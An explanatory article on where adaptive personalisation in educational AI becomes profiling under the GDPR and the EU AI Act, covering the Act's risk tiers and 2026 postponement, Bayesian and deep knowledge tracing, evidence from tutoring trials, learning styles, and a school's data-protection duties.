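# Where adaptive personalization ends and prohibited profiling begins in AI systems

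## What adaptive systems and profiling are, and how EU law sorts them

Adaptive personalization means changing what a system shows or does for a person based on data about that person. In school mathematics software, for example, a student works through a set of fraction problems, and the program marks each answer and records it, along with the time she took and whether she asked for a hint. From a few dozen of these records, it estimates how likely she is to get the next question right. If the estimate for adding fractions with different denominators is 40 percent, the program gives her another easy question with a worked example beside it.

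Few people would want a regulator involved in that. But the 40 percent stays in a database, where other people can use it. Her teacher could count it towards her term grade. Her school could combine it with her attendance in an early-warning system, a model that predicts which students will fail or drop out so that staff can step in, and the model might flag her. The company behind the program could show her parents an advertisement for private tuition in the week the number fell. All four uses rely on the same data, and perhaps the same arithmetic, but they differ in who acts on the number and how much a mistake could harm her. If the estimate is wrong, she spends ten minutes on an unsuitable exercise when the program uses it to pick one, but the error goes on her school record when her teacher uses it for a grade.

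The stored answers and the estimates drawn from them make up a learner model, the record a teaching system keeps of what a student knows, does or is like, and uses to choose what comes next. A user model is the same kind of record or inference about a user of any system, such as a film service's estimate of someone's taste or an AI assistant's note that the person it is talking to has a small child. Learning analytics is the wider activity of collecting and analyzing data about students to understand or improve their learning. It doesn't have to involve adaptation. For example, a university might use last year's login records to redesign a course without tailoring it to individual students.

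The line between personalization and prohibited profiling is hard to draw partly because officials view personalized teaching favorably. The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026), a report on generative AI in education, lists personalised tutoring and individual support for students with special needs among the advantages, and data privacy among the risks. The benefits and the privacy risk come from the same data, because an AI tutor cannot adapt its help to a student without keeping information about them.

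### Profiling in ordinary speech and in law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, defines profiling in Article 4(4). Thomas Helbing's *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, summarises the definition as automated processing that evaluates something personal about someone, for example by analysing or predicting their behaviour, finances or health. In ordinary speech, "profiling" is an accusation that suggests police stopping people because of their skin colour or a company secretly compiling dossiers, but the legal definition does not require secrecy, prejudice or harm. On its face, it is wide enough to cover an automated estimate of a student's skill with fractions.

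Article 22 of the GDPR restricts what someone may do with a profile, while the GDPR's general rules govern the making of profiles. Bird & Bird's *Profiling and automated decision-taking*, a law firm's guide to the GDPR, says that proposals to restrict any profiling did not make it into the final text. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the GDPR*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes the provision as hotly contested and the outcome as narrower than the first proposal. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely on automated processing" and that have legal effects or affect them about as seriously. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented, and safeguards must accompany them.

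"Prohibited profiling" may refer to a decision that Article 22 of the GDPR rules out, a profile built from data that the company had no lawful ground to hold, or a practice that the AI Act bans outright. These rules have different tests, and different authorities enforce them, so a school can comply with one and break another with the same software.

The GDPR applies whenever someone processes information about an identifiable person, with or without AI. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems and sorts them by risk. It uses the GDPR's definition of profiling unchanged, but adds a rule that a system on its high-risk list that profiles people cannot use the exemption open to some other listed systems, as the law firm Cuatrecasas points out. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the Act for educational technology, notes that the Act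 leaves the GDPR intact and that most of the high-risk uses in education involve pupils' personal data.

The GDPR rules may still change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending them, in a package separate from the changes to the AI Act. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the proposal was still before the Council, where the member states negotiate, and that the latest compromise text had deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a Council draft had also dropped an attempt to weaken Article 22. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the article as still in force in the EU.

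### The four tiers of the AI Act

The Act covers only AI systems, which must infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A program that follows a programmer's rule to move every student to the next page after three right answers probably isn't covered, while one that estimates mastery from patterns in thousands of students' answers probably is. The GDPR applies to both as soon as they store a named student's results.

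The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the tiers as a pyramid, with nine banned practices at the top. These include social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions. The maximum fine for these practices is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

The next category is high-risk systems, which the Act allows subject to duties covering risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Annex III lists eight areas in which certain uses count as high-risk, including education. The Commission gives exam scoring as an example. The list also covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes to steer the learning process, so even choosing a student's next exercise may count as high-risk. The companies and institutions responsible face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover for most breaches.

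The third tier consists of transparency duties. Chatbots must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, and generated text, images, audio and video must carry a mark that shows their origin. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a legal introduction to the Act, explains that the concern is impersonation or deceit. All other systems form the base of the pyramid, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, labels "minimal-to-no risk (not regulated)". That label is not quite accurate, since providers and deployers of any AI system must still support AI literacy among their staff, though the 2026 amendment softened that duty. The label also refers only to the AI Act, so a recommendation engine in this tier can still break data protection law.

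A system can also sit on more than one level, which the pyramid doesn't show. The transparency duties apply whatever the risk class, as Eduverse notes, so a chatbot that grades essays has to meet the high-risk requirements and also disclose that it is a chatbot. General-purpose AI models, the large models underneath assistants such as ChatGPT or Gemini, are outside the pyramid. They have their own chapter, with duties that depend on the model's capabilities.

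### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the mathematics example, the software company is the provider and the school is the deployer. If the program were high-risk, the company would have more duties than the school, including technical documentation and risk management. The school would have to follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, check that the data it feeds in are relevant, and keep logs.

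The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a deployer in a way that excludes anyone using a system for a "personal non-professional activity". A student who signs up for the same program at home to practise therefore has no deployer's duties, and there may be no deployer at all. This matters more for assistants that people use on their own than for school software, which nearly always involves an institution.

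A school can also become a provider under Article 25, and take on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it. The rules are less clear for commissioned software. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) singles out the phrase about having a system developed, and the question of how much control over an outside developer makes the client a provider. The answer would matter to a university that hires a contractor to build a model that predicts dropout.

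Classification depends mostly on intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown in the instructions, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation. Two identical programs can therefore belong to different tiers if their makers describe them differently. This seems to invite evasion, since a company could sell a grading tool and write in the small print that it may not be used for grading.

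The European Commission tries to close that gap in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads them to mean that a disclaimer in the terms and conditions will not keep a system out of the high-risk class if the marketing, examples or product descriptions encourage a high-risk use. A provider whose system has several uses should list them all, so that any high-risk use can be identified. Under this approach, a mathematics company that calls its product a practice tool, but whose brochure shows a teacher converting mastery estimates into term grades, would struggle to keep it out of the high-risk class. The guidelines are a draft and are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the national authorities that enforce the Act are likely to follow them.

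If the brochure doesn't suggest using the program for marks and the teacher thinks of it herself, the intended purpose stays as the company described it, and the question becomes whether the school has repurposed the program. The Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for uses outside the intended purpose that a provider could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. A provider could easily predict that a teacher short of marks at the end of term would use the program this way. Intended purpose is a tolerable guide for a product with one use, but a much weaker one for a general-purpose assistant, which the Act defines by its capacity to serve many purposes.

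### Which rules apply now

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and cover every system, however old (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). The transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, when the high-risk duties for education were also due to start.

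The European Union postponed the high-risk duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the duties were due to start. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for everything on the Annex III list, including education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Older articles and compliance guides that give August 2026 as the start date are out of date.

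The legislators' stated reason was that the harmonised standards and the national bodies that check compliance were not ready on time. Companies were supposed to be able to rely on these standards, which are technical documents that give providers who follow them a presumption of compliance with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament note, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

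Because of the postponement, until December 2027 a company can sell schools a program that grades students without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although the bans and the GDPR still apply. A system already on the market on 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A state school may well count as a public authority, while a private tutoring company would not. It is uncertain how much the exception for existing systems will help makers of adaptive software, because these products change often and the regulation's text does not settle which updates count as a significant change in design.

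From 2 December 2027, certain deployers, including public bodies and private providers of public services, will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using an Annex III system. This requirement will cover most schools. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has published a draft template for the assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

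The amendment also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and do not concern user modelling. The amendment also widened the supervisory role of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm. Where one company or group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office alone supervises that system, with some exceptions. The maker of a large assistant will therefore usually answer to the AI Office, while the maker of a mathematics program will usually answer to a national authority.

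The Commission must review the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses every year, and in May 2026 it concluded that amending them would be premature. The categories will therefore probably stay as they are for a while, and the harder task is deciding where particular systems belong. The student's 40 percent is an inference about fractions, but the same clicks and pauses might support one about her attention or mood. The 40 percent could be used to choose an exercise or set a grade, and she may be in a classroom, in an exam or at home with an assistant that remembers her. The remaining question is which inferences, uses and settings make permitted adaptation restricted or forbidden.

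## How a learner model is built and what it can infer

The 40 percent in the mathematics example is an estimate of something that nobody can observe. The program records that the student typed 5/6 and that 5/6 was right, but it can't record whether she can add fractions, because a student who can't will sometimes guess well and a student who can will sometimes copy a digit wrongly. Every learner model has to infer what a student knows from her answers. The best-known method for doing this dates from the early 1990s and uses only simple arithmetic.

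### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, described software that taught students to write short Lisp programs. They had broken the early lessons into 35 small rules. For each rule, the tutor kept a probability that the student had learned it and revised that probability every time she had a chance to use the rule. Their fuller 1995 account became the standard reference. The method is now called Bayesian knowledge tracing, after Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

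The method assumes that a student either has a skill or doesn't. She can acquire it after any question and, in the standard version, never loses it. Four probabilities describe each skill. The prior is the chance that she had the skill before the first question. The learning rate, T, is the chance that she acquires it after a question if she didn't already have it. The slip rate, S, is the chance that she answers wrongly despite having the skill, and the guess rate, G, is the chance that she answers correctly without it.

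Suppose that for adding fractions the prior is 0.30, T is 0.20, S is 0.10 and G is 0.20. The student can get the first question right by having the skill and not slipping, which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, or by lacking the skill and guessing correctly, which has a probability of 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. Her total probability of a correct answer is therefore 0.41, and a figure like the 40 percent in the example is calculated the same way.

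Now she answers correctly. Of the 0.41, the part that came from knowledge is 0.27, so the chance that she has the skill is 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66. Writing P(L) for the current estimate that she has the skill, the general formula is:

P(L | right) = P(L)(1 − S) / ( P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G )

The program then allows for what she may have learned from the question and its feedback. There is a 0.34 chance that she still lacked the skill, and a fifth of that moves across, which gives 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.20 = 0.73. In general:

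new P(L) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer))T

The 0.73 becomes the starting point for the second question, and the same two steps repeat.

| Question | Her answer | Estimate from the answer | Estimate after the learning step | Chance of getting the next one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she starts | – | – | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 1 | right | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 2 | right | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
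| 3 | right | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Corbett and Anderson's tutor counted a rule as mastered at 0.95, so three right answers in a row would let her move on. If she gets the first question wrong instead, the program uses the companion formula:

P(L | wrong) = P(L)S / ( P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G) )

This gives 0.03 / 0.59 = 0.05, and the learning step raises it to 0.24. A wrong answer lowers her estimate very little because the learning step includes a one-in-five chance that she learned from the mistake. With these settings the estimate cannot drop below 0.20, and a student who got every question wrong would settle at about 0.23. A slip straight after the third right answer would lower her estimate from 0.99 to 0.93, back under the threshold.

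Software fits the four values to other students' logs, choosing those that best explain the sequences of right and wrong answers. Using *pyBKT*, a free library for this purpose, Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021) estimated a prior of 0.17, a learning rate of 0.13 and a guess rate of 0.26 for a skill called "Polynomial Factors" in logs from ASSISTments, an American online mathematics platform. The program therefore has an estimate of a new student before she has answered anything, based on people who took the course before her.

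Corbett and Anderson used the same values for every student, which may explain a problem in their results. They gave 25 students 40 required exercises, plus as many extra ones as each needed to reach 0.95 on every rule. The number of extra exercises ranged from 1 to 49. If 0.95 had represented the same level of knowledge for every student, the number of exercises should not have predicted scores on the quiz afterwards. But students who had needed more exercises tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44. Other factors could have contributed, such as the quiz's different coding environment or differences in how much students revised. But Corbett and Anderson also suspected that shared values underrate strong students and overrate weak ones. When they split the class by quiz score and fitted each half separately, the average prior was 0.63 for the stronger half and 0.49 for the weaker.

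### Models a student could read, and models she couldn't

Item response theory, which test designers use to score exams, places student ability and question difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the two. It is 50 percent when they are equal and 73 percent when the student is one unit ahead. According to *RegKT* (2026), a paper on making neural learner models easier to interpret, the theory doesn't account for knowledge growing over time. It therefore suits a two-hour exam better than a term of practice. The result is easy for a student to read, but it is one number for a whole test, so she couldn't use it to decide what to work on.

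Deep knowledge tracing replaces the four parameters with a neural network. The network takes in a student's answers in order, across all skills, and after each one estimates the student's probability of success on every skill in the course. It usually predicts better than the Bayesian method. *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (Ding and Larson, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.82 against 0.63 for the Bayesian method on one set of ASSISTments logs. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) On a later set the gap was much smaller, 0.70 against 0.64. Badrinath and colleagues cite work in which accounting for forgetting was enough to make the Bayesian method about as accurate as the network on several datasets.

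It is harder to tell what the network has learned about a student. According to *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021), it represents her knowledge in its hidden state, a long list of unlabelled numbers. Ding and Larson tested the network with an imaginary student who answered 100 questions on a single skill, all correctly. After 20 answers, it predicted a better than 50% chance that she would answer correctly on most of the other skills, whichever skill she had practised. They concluded that it was tracking something closer to general ability than separate skills. When they left the internal connections at random values and trained only the output layer, the network did almost as well as the full version (0.79 against 0.82).

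Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, classify neural knowledge tracing as partly transparent because researchers can trace which answers changed which estimates. Ding and Larson's results make it hard to be that confident. A student could read the network's output, but no teacher could give her a good reason why a wrong answer in geometry had lowered her estimate for fractions.

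Tutors built on large language models often keep no learner model and respond to whatever is in the conversation. Hooshyar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Borchers and Shou gave three language models 75 real tutoring situations, removing one element at a time, such as the hint or the student's wrong steps. The responses changed noticeably only when the wrong steps were missing.

Language models have also done poorly at predicting students' answers. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared small specialised models with three general language models on 1,600 students from an online learning platform. The specialised models were right 72 to 73 percent of the time, and the general models, which had not been trained for the task, were right 59 to 67 percent of the time. A rule that used only each question's average score reached 66.5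 percent. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), four larger open models scored 52 to 56 percent against a baseline of 51. Hooshyar and colleagues found an AUC of 0.83 for deep knowledge tracing and 0.69 for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, which rose to 0.77 after extra training. These tests left out the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

Developers have responded by giving language models a record to work from. *DeepTutor* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutor that writes a profile of the student in ordinary text. One part summarises past sessions, another lists her recurring confusions and knowledge gaps with the evidence for each, and a third holds the tutor's notes on how to teach her. The tutor updates all three after every session and uses them to choose its next questions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, covers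 several other tutors, including one that feeds knowledge-tracing estimates to a language model and one that lets old skills decay on a forgetting curve. The survey finds that such tutors lack checks on what goes into the record and ways to restore it after a bad entry.

Researchers call a model that students can inspect an open learner model. Bayesian knowledge tracing suits this purpose because a student can read an estimate such as "adding fractions: 0.73" and even redo the arithmetic. Newer methods predict better, but Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025) write in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery* that Bayesian knowledge tracing is still used in real products because teachers can understand its estimates. A text profile is even easier to read, but its format doesn't limit it to skills, so "confuses numerator and denominator" can appear next to "gives up when the numbers get large".

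### From skills to forecasts

Those two notes differ in how far they go beyond what the student did. The inferences a system might make about her range from what she can do now to what will become of her, and the support for them generally weakens along that range.

Estimating skill takes the least data, only right and wrong answers labeled with the skill each one tests. The evidence for these estimates is good but modest. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a gain of six points over a rule that ignores the student, which is useful over hundreds of questions but unreliable on any single one. Zhang and colleagues studied 543 users of Rori, a mathematics tutor that runs on WhatsApp in several African countries. Students who finished a lesson with a skill estimate of 0.98 or more got 83 percent of the next lesson right, compared with 53 percent for those who finished below 0.3. The gap shrank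 to about seven points after the researchers allowed for differences between students and between problems, so much of the raw difference came from some students doing better in general.

Inferring a student's work habits requires timestamps and click records. ASSISTments logs how many attempts a student made, how many hints she asked for and how long she took. These logs are reliable records of behaviour, and some of the data helps to estimate skill, since a wrong answer after two seconds is probably a careless guess. Researchers also use such logs to identify students who practise a skill repeatedly without mastering it. The inference goes wrong when it moves from the behaviour to its cause, because a four-minute pause may mean persistence, confusion, a slow connection or an interruption by a sibling.

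Inferring attention or emotion usually requires a new kind of data, such as a camera image, a voice recording or a sensor reading, although some systems use only clicks. *Integrating artificial intelligence to assess emotions in learning environments*, a review of the field, describes MetaTutor, a program that gives students feedback on how their emotions affect their learning and guides them in regulating those emotions. The review also reports a consensus among researchers that tutoring systems could be much more effective if they adapted to students' emotional states. That consensus is a hope about future systems, and the scientific basis for reading emotions from faces and voices is disputed. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in education institutions.

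Stable traits include general ability, personality, motivation and preferred ways of learning. A system needs either a questionnaire or a long record across many subjects to infer them. Inferring ability has the best support, since exam designers have measured it for decades, and deep knowledge tracing seems to measure it too, though nobody intended that. A company could therefore describe its product as tracking skills while the underlying model rated the student's general ability. Support for inferring the other traits ranges from moderate to none.

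To predict whether a student will fail a course or drop out, a model needs the records of earlier students whose results the school already knows, and often attendance or family background data as well. The model's accuracy varies widely between schools.

### What tutoring systems achieve

Researchers have tested adaptive tutors for about forty years, mostly by comparing students who used one with students in ordinary lessons. They express the difference in test scores in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th to the 58th percentile.

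*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) pooled 50 controlled evaluations and found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 75th. Tutored students did better in 46 of the 50 evaluations. Other reviews that Kulik and Fletcher cite found gains of 0.58 and 0.43. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper), covering only school mathematics, found "perhaps a small positive effect", which Kulik and Fletcher put at about 0.05.

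Much of the disagreement comes from which tests researchers used. Kulik and Fletcher found that gains depended heavily on whether researchers wrote their own test to fit what the software taught or used a standardised one. Several evaluations of Cognitive Tutor, the most widely used system, used standardised tests and found effects of 0.03, −0.06, −0.07 and, for geometry, −0.19. Practising exactly the problems on a test gives students an advantage that may not carry over to other tests, so the smaller figures from standardised tests are the better guide to what a school should expect.

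The largest trial fits that reading. John Pane of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, which combines software with a classroom curriculum, in 70 high schools and 76 middle schools across seven US states. They paired similar schools and randomly chose one from each pair to use the program. IES, the US Department of Education's research arm and the study's funder, reports no significant difference in the first year. In the second year, high schools using the program gained about 0.2. Middle schools showed a similar gain, but it was not statistically significant.

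The program in the trial was supposed to keep students on a topic until its learner model showed mastery. Using the trial's computer logs, Sales and Pane (2018) found that students often moved on without reaching mastery and worked through units out of order. They did this substantially more in the second year, when the benefit was larger, so nobody can credit the gain to the learner model alone. The mastery rule may still have been useful, because teachers may have been overriding it sensibly as they got to know the software.

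Newer research has the same weakness. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* (Létourneau, Deslandes Martineau et al., 2025) covered 28 studies with 4,597 pupils. Seven of the eight studies that compared a tutoring system with ordinary teaching found a significant benefit. The advantage over simpler software without AI was smaller, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from practice and instant feedback. Half of the studies lasted less than a week, and none of the articles discussed ethics. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Supported Instruction on Student Learning in STEM* (Doğan, Kılıç et al., 2026) also describes the findings in science and mathematics as too mixed for firm conclusions.

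Trials of tutors built on language models show more clearly that the design of the tutor matters more than the presence of AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, includes one with 839 high school students in Turkey. Those who practised with plain GPT-4 solved more problems during practice but scored 0.19 standard deviations below the control group on an exam without help. Those who used a version instructed to act as a tutor scored about the same as the control group (−0.01).

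Other trials found benefits. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils preparing for GCSE science, the exams English pupils take at about 16, gained 0.33 from an AI tutor over their usual revision. However, 31 percent of them never took the final test, and more dropped out of the control group than the tutored group, which may have distorted the result. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American graduate entrance exam. The researchers had defined "equivalent" as within a quarter of a standard deviation either way. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which covers 7,200 students over three semesters, lecturers built AI tools for their own courses, and students did better in supervised, in-person exams.

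*StudentBench* is the most informative of these on how much a system needs to know about a student. Its AI tutors had one set of instructions for planning lessons and another for live teaching, and they drew up a study plan from the student's pre-test. They matched a human tutor without a camera, a personality test or school records. The trial doesn't show what a longer memory would have added. Zhao and colleagues tried to measure that, and report an average improvement of 10.8 percent on their measures of personalised teaching. But a language model simulated the students in their tests, so the result doesn't yet show whether people learn more.

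### Learning styles

Adaptation can also go wrong by profiling a trait that makes no difference to learning. Many teachers believe that some people learn best by seeing, others by hearing or by doing, and that lessons should match. This idea appears even in research on tutoring systems. Létourneau and colleagues describe adaptive platforms in their introduction as shaping content "to fit individual learning styles and paces", but give no evidence for the styles.

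To test the idea that students learn better when teaching matches their style, researchers have to sort students by style, assign them at random to pictures or spoken explanation, and give everyone the same exam. If matching works, the "visual" students do better with pictures and the "auditory" ones do better with speech. If both groups do better with pictures, pictures are the better way to teach that topic and the students' styles are irrelevant. In 2008 the psychologist Harold Pashler and three colleagues searched for studies of this kind and found very few, several of which contradicted the idea.

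A 2024 meta-analysis of 21 studies by Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger did find that matching instruction to learning styles had an average benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations. But only about a quarter of the outcomes showed the crossed pattern the theory predicts, in which each group does better under its own method. Without that pattern, an average gain can mean that one teaching method was better for everybody. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger judged the benefits too small and too rare to justify using the approach widely.

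Labelling a child a visual learner also does some harm. A program that does this may show a nine-year-old less text for years, when she needs to practise reading. The program would work just as well without the label.

### What adaptation needs

Kulik and Fletcher describe computer scientist Kurt VanLehn's distinction between two loops in tutoring, which helps show which inferences a tutor needs. In the inner loop, the tutor helps with the current problem by giving a hint or correction, which requires only the student's current work. In the outer loop, it chooses the next problem, which requires an estimate of the student's skill. The Borchers and Shou experiment is consistent with the claim about the inner loop, since only the student's wrong steps changed the language models' replies.

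Data on a student's habits can help a little. Response times can separate a guess from an honest mistake, and after repeated failures the program can try a different explanation. Neither use requires the program to infer that the student is lazy or anxious. None of the larger trials above tested adaptation to emotion, so the case for it rests on expected benefits. A forecast that a student will fail in June doesn't help the program choose her next fraction problem, though a teacher deciding whom to help might want one.

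Accessibility is the one case in which a learner model may need to record a lasting trait. A student with dyslexia or poor eyesight may need a different font, more time or a screen reader for as long as she uses the software. But she, her parents or her school can tell the program that, so it doesn't have to infer a disability from her clicks.

Bayesian knowledge tracing updates its estimate of a student's skill using only the current estimate and the newest answer, so a program could delete every earlier answer and still choose the same next exercise. Fitting the model's four parameters requires long sequences of answers, but not students' names. The ASSISTments logs that Hooshyar and colleagues used contain much more than this. They record hints, attempts and response times for about 603,000 interactions, each under a student's identifier.

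## Whether a learner model counts as profiling in law

A tutoring system that stores one probability per skill contains far less information about a student than the ASSISTments logs do, but under EU law it almost certainly still profiles her. Most of the resulting duties already apply to a school's ordinary pupil records, and the GDPR reserves its strict limits for certain decisions and certain kinds of inference.

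### The three elements of the definition

The standard reading of the GDPR's definition of profiling (Article 4(4)) comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). The Working Party brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines.

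The Working Party finds three elements in the definition: automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating personal aspects of an individual. Human involvement doesn't necessarily take an activity outside the definition, because Article 4(4), unlike Article 22, doesn't contain the word "solely". The AI Act uses the same definition, so the European Commission restated the test in its draft high-risk guidelines. It added that AI systems always meet the first element, so providers need to check only the other two.

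The main difficulty is interpreting the word "evaluate". The Working Party takes it to imply an assessment or judgement about a person, so sorting people by known facts such as age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. For example, a shop that counts its customers by age group to get an overall picture draws no conclusion about any individual customer. Whether such sorting counts as profiling depends on its purpose, a point the Commission repeats in its draft.

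The case for treating a mastery estimate as profiling has three premises:

1. Software calculates the estimate.
2. The calculation uses the answers of a student whom the school can identify.
3. The estimate assesses what she can do and predicts how she will do on the next question.

The examples in Article 4(4) are only illustrative, because they follow the words "in particular", so the definition can cover performance at school even though the article mentions only performance at work. Both the Working Party and the Commission give a person's "ability to perform a task" as an example of what profiling predicts. Knowledge tracing also fits the three stages of profiling that the Working Party takes from a Council of Europe recommendation: collecting data, finding correlations and applying them to an individual. A company gathers old answer logs, fits its model to them and uses the result on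 a new student. The GDPR applies at every stage, so a company that fits its model to data from last year's named students needs a lawful ground for the fitting too.

Neither set of guidelines binds a court, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on a learner model. But each premise rests on the plain wording of the article, so a school would be unwise to count on a judge disagreeing.

### Ways around the definition

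The learner model evaluates the student, because its output, 0.73, is the probability that the student has the skill. The program has already marked 5/6 as right before the model runs. A developer might still argue that the program evaluates answers and not people, and the Commission's customs example gives this some support. In that example, a system that uses the container number, route and payment method to estimate whether a shipment breaks import rules evaluates goods, even though traders are responsible for them.

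The Court of Justice rejected a similar separation in *Nowak* (C-434/16) in 2017, when it held that a trainee accountant's written exam answers were his personal data, partly because they showed what he knew and could do. The Commission takes the same approach to work. For example, it says a tool that compares recruiters' decisions with earlier patterns to catch inconsistencies profiles the recruiters.

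The objection does hold for software that marks one answer and keeps no record of it. The Working Party contrasts a speeding fine based on a single camera reading, which need not involve profiling, with a fine that depends on how someone has driven over time, which does. Marking one answer is like the first case, and knowledge tracing is like the second. By the same reasoning, a tutor that corrects a student's current working and stores nothing probably falls outside the definition, as does a difficulty rating for a question if nobody can trace it back to the students who answered.

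Running the model on the student's tablet is good for privacy, but it can still be profiling because Article 4(4) doesn't mention where the processing happens. The location can affect who is responsible for it. The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If a school hands out the tablets and tells students to use the program, the school is the controller even if no estimate leaves the device. If a student installs the program herself and its maker receives nothing, there may be no controller, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities.

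Pseudonyms are a better defence, though mainly for the company. If the software knows the student only as number 4471 and the school keeps the list of names, the data are still personal for the school, which can look her up. Whether they are personal for the company depends on whether it could identify her. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. The GDPR may not apply to data held by a recipient with no realistic way of identifying the people concerned.

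Few school products meet that condition, because students log in with school email addresses or type their names into answers. Even when the law doesn't apply to the company, it still applies to the school, which uses the estimate on a student its teachers know.

When the program sorts students by level, it is profiling them, whereas a shop that sorts customers by age is only classifying them. A student's age is a fact on file, but the program infers her level from her answers and groups her by what it expects her to manage. The Working Party describes profiling in almost those words. Grouping students by school year, or by the course they signed up for, would be plain classification. So would counting how many students in a year group have estimates below 0.50, if the head teacher only wants to know whether to hire another mathematics teacher, although producing those estimates would still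 be profiling.

### What a school owes the student

Under Article 29 Working Party guidance, organisations may profile people if they follow the data protection principles and have a lawful basis. For a state school, the natural basis is its public task, which must be clearly grounded in law. Consent is a poor substitute because a student who can refuse profiling only by refusing her mathematics homework does not have a free choice.

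A private tutoring company can rely on its contract or its legitimate interests as the legal basis for processing a learner's data. The Working Party reads the contract basis narrowly: an online shop needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel, but it doesn't need a profile of her tastes, even if the small print mentions one. In a product sold as adaptive, an estimate of the learner's skill is closer to the address, since the program can't do what the customer paid for without it, while a record of the evenings on which the learner sounds discouraged is closer to the profile.

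Relying on legitimate interests requires a balancing exercise. The factors the Working Party lists are how detailed the profile is, how much of the learner it covers, how it affects her, and what safeguards exist. The first two would favor a profile of twelve skill estimates but weigh against a text profile that also describes her temper and family.

The school must also tell the student, in language she can follow, that the program estimates her skills and how it uses the estimates. She can ask for a copy of them and have errors corrected. If her brother answered ten questions under her login, she can have the school exclude his answers. She can object to profiling whose legal basis is a public task or legitimate interests, and the school must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the profiling is for direct marketing, the school must always stop when she objects.

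Data collected for one purpose can't be freely used for another. The Working Party gives the example of an app that uses location data to find nearby restaurants, then uses the same data to infer that its user gets home late and advertise pizza to him. The Working Party doubts that this fits the original purpose and thinks the company may need consent. Targeting a child with an advertisement for private tuition in the week that her mastery estimate falls raises the same problem.

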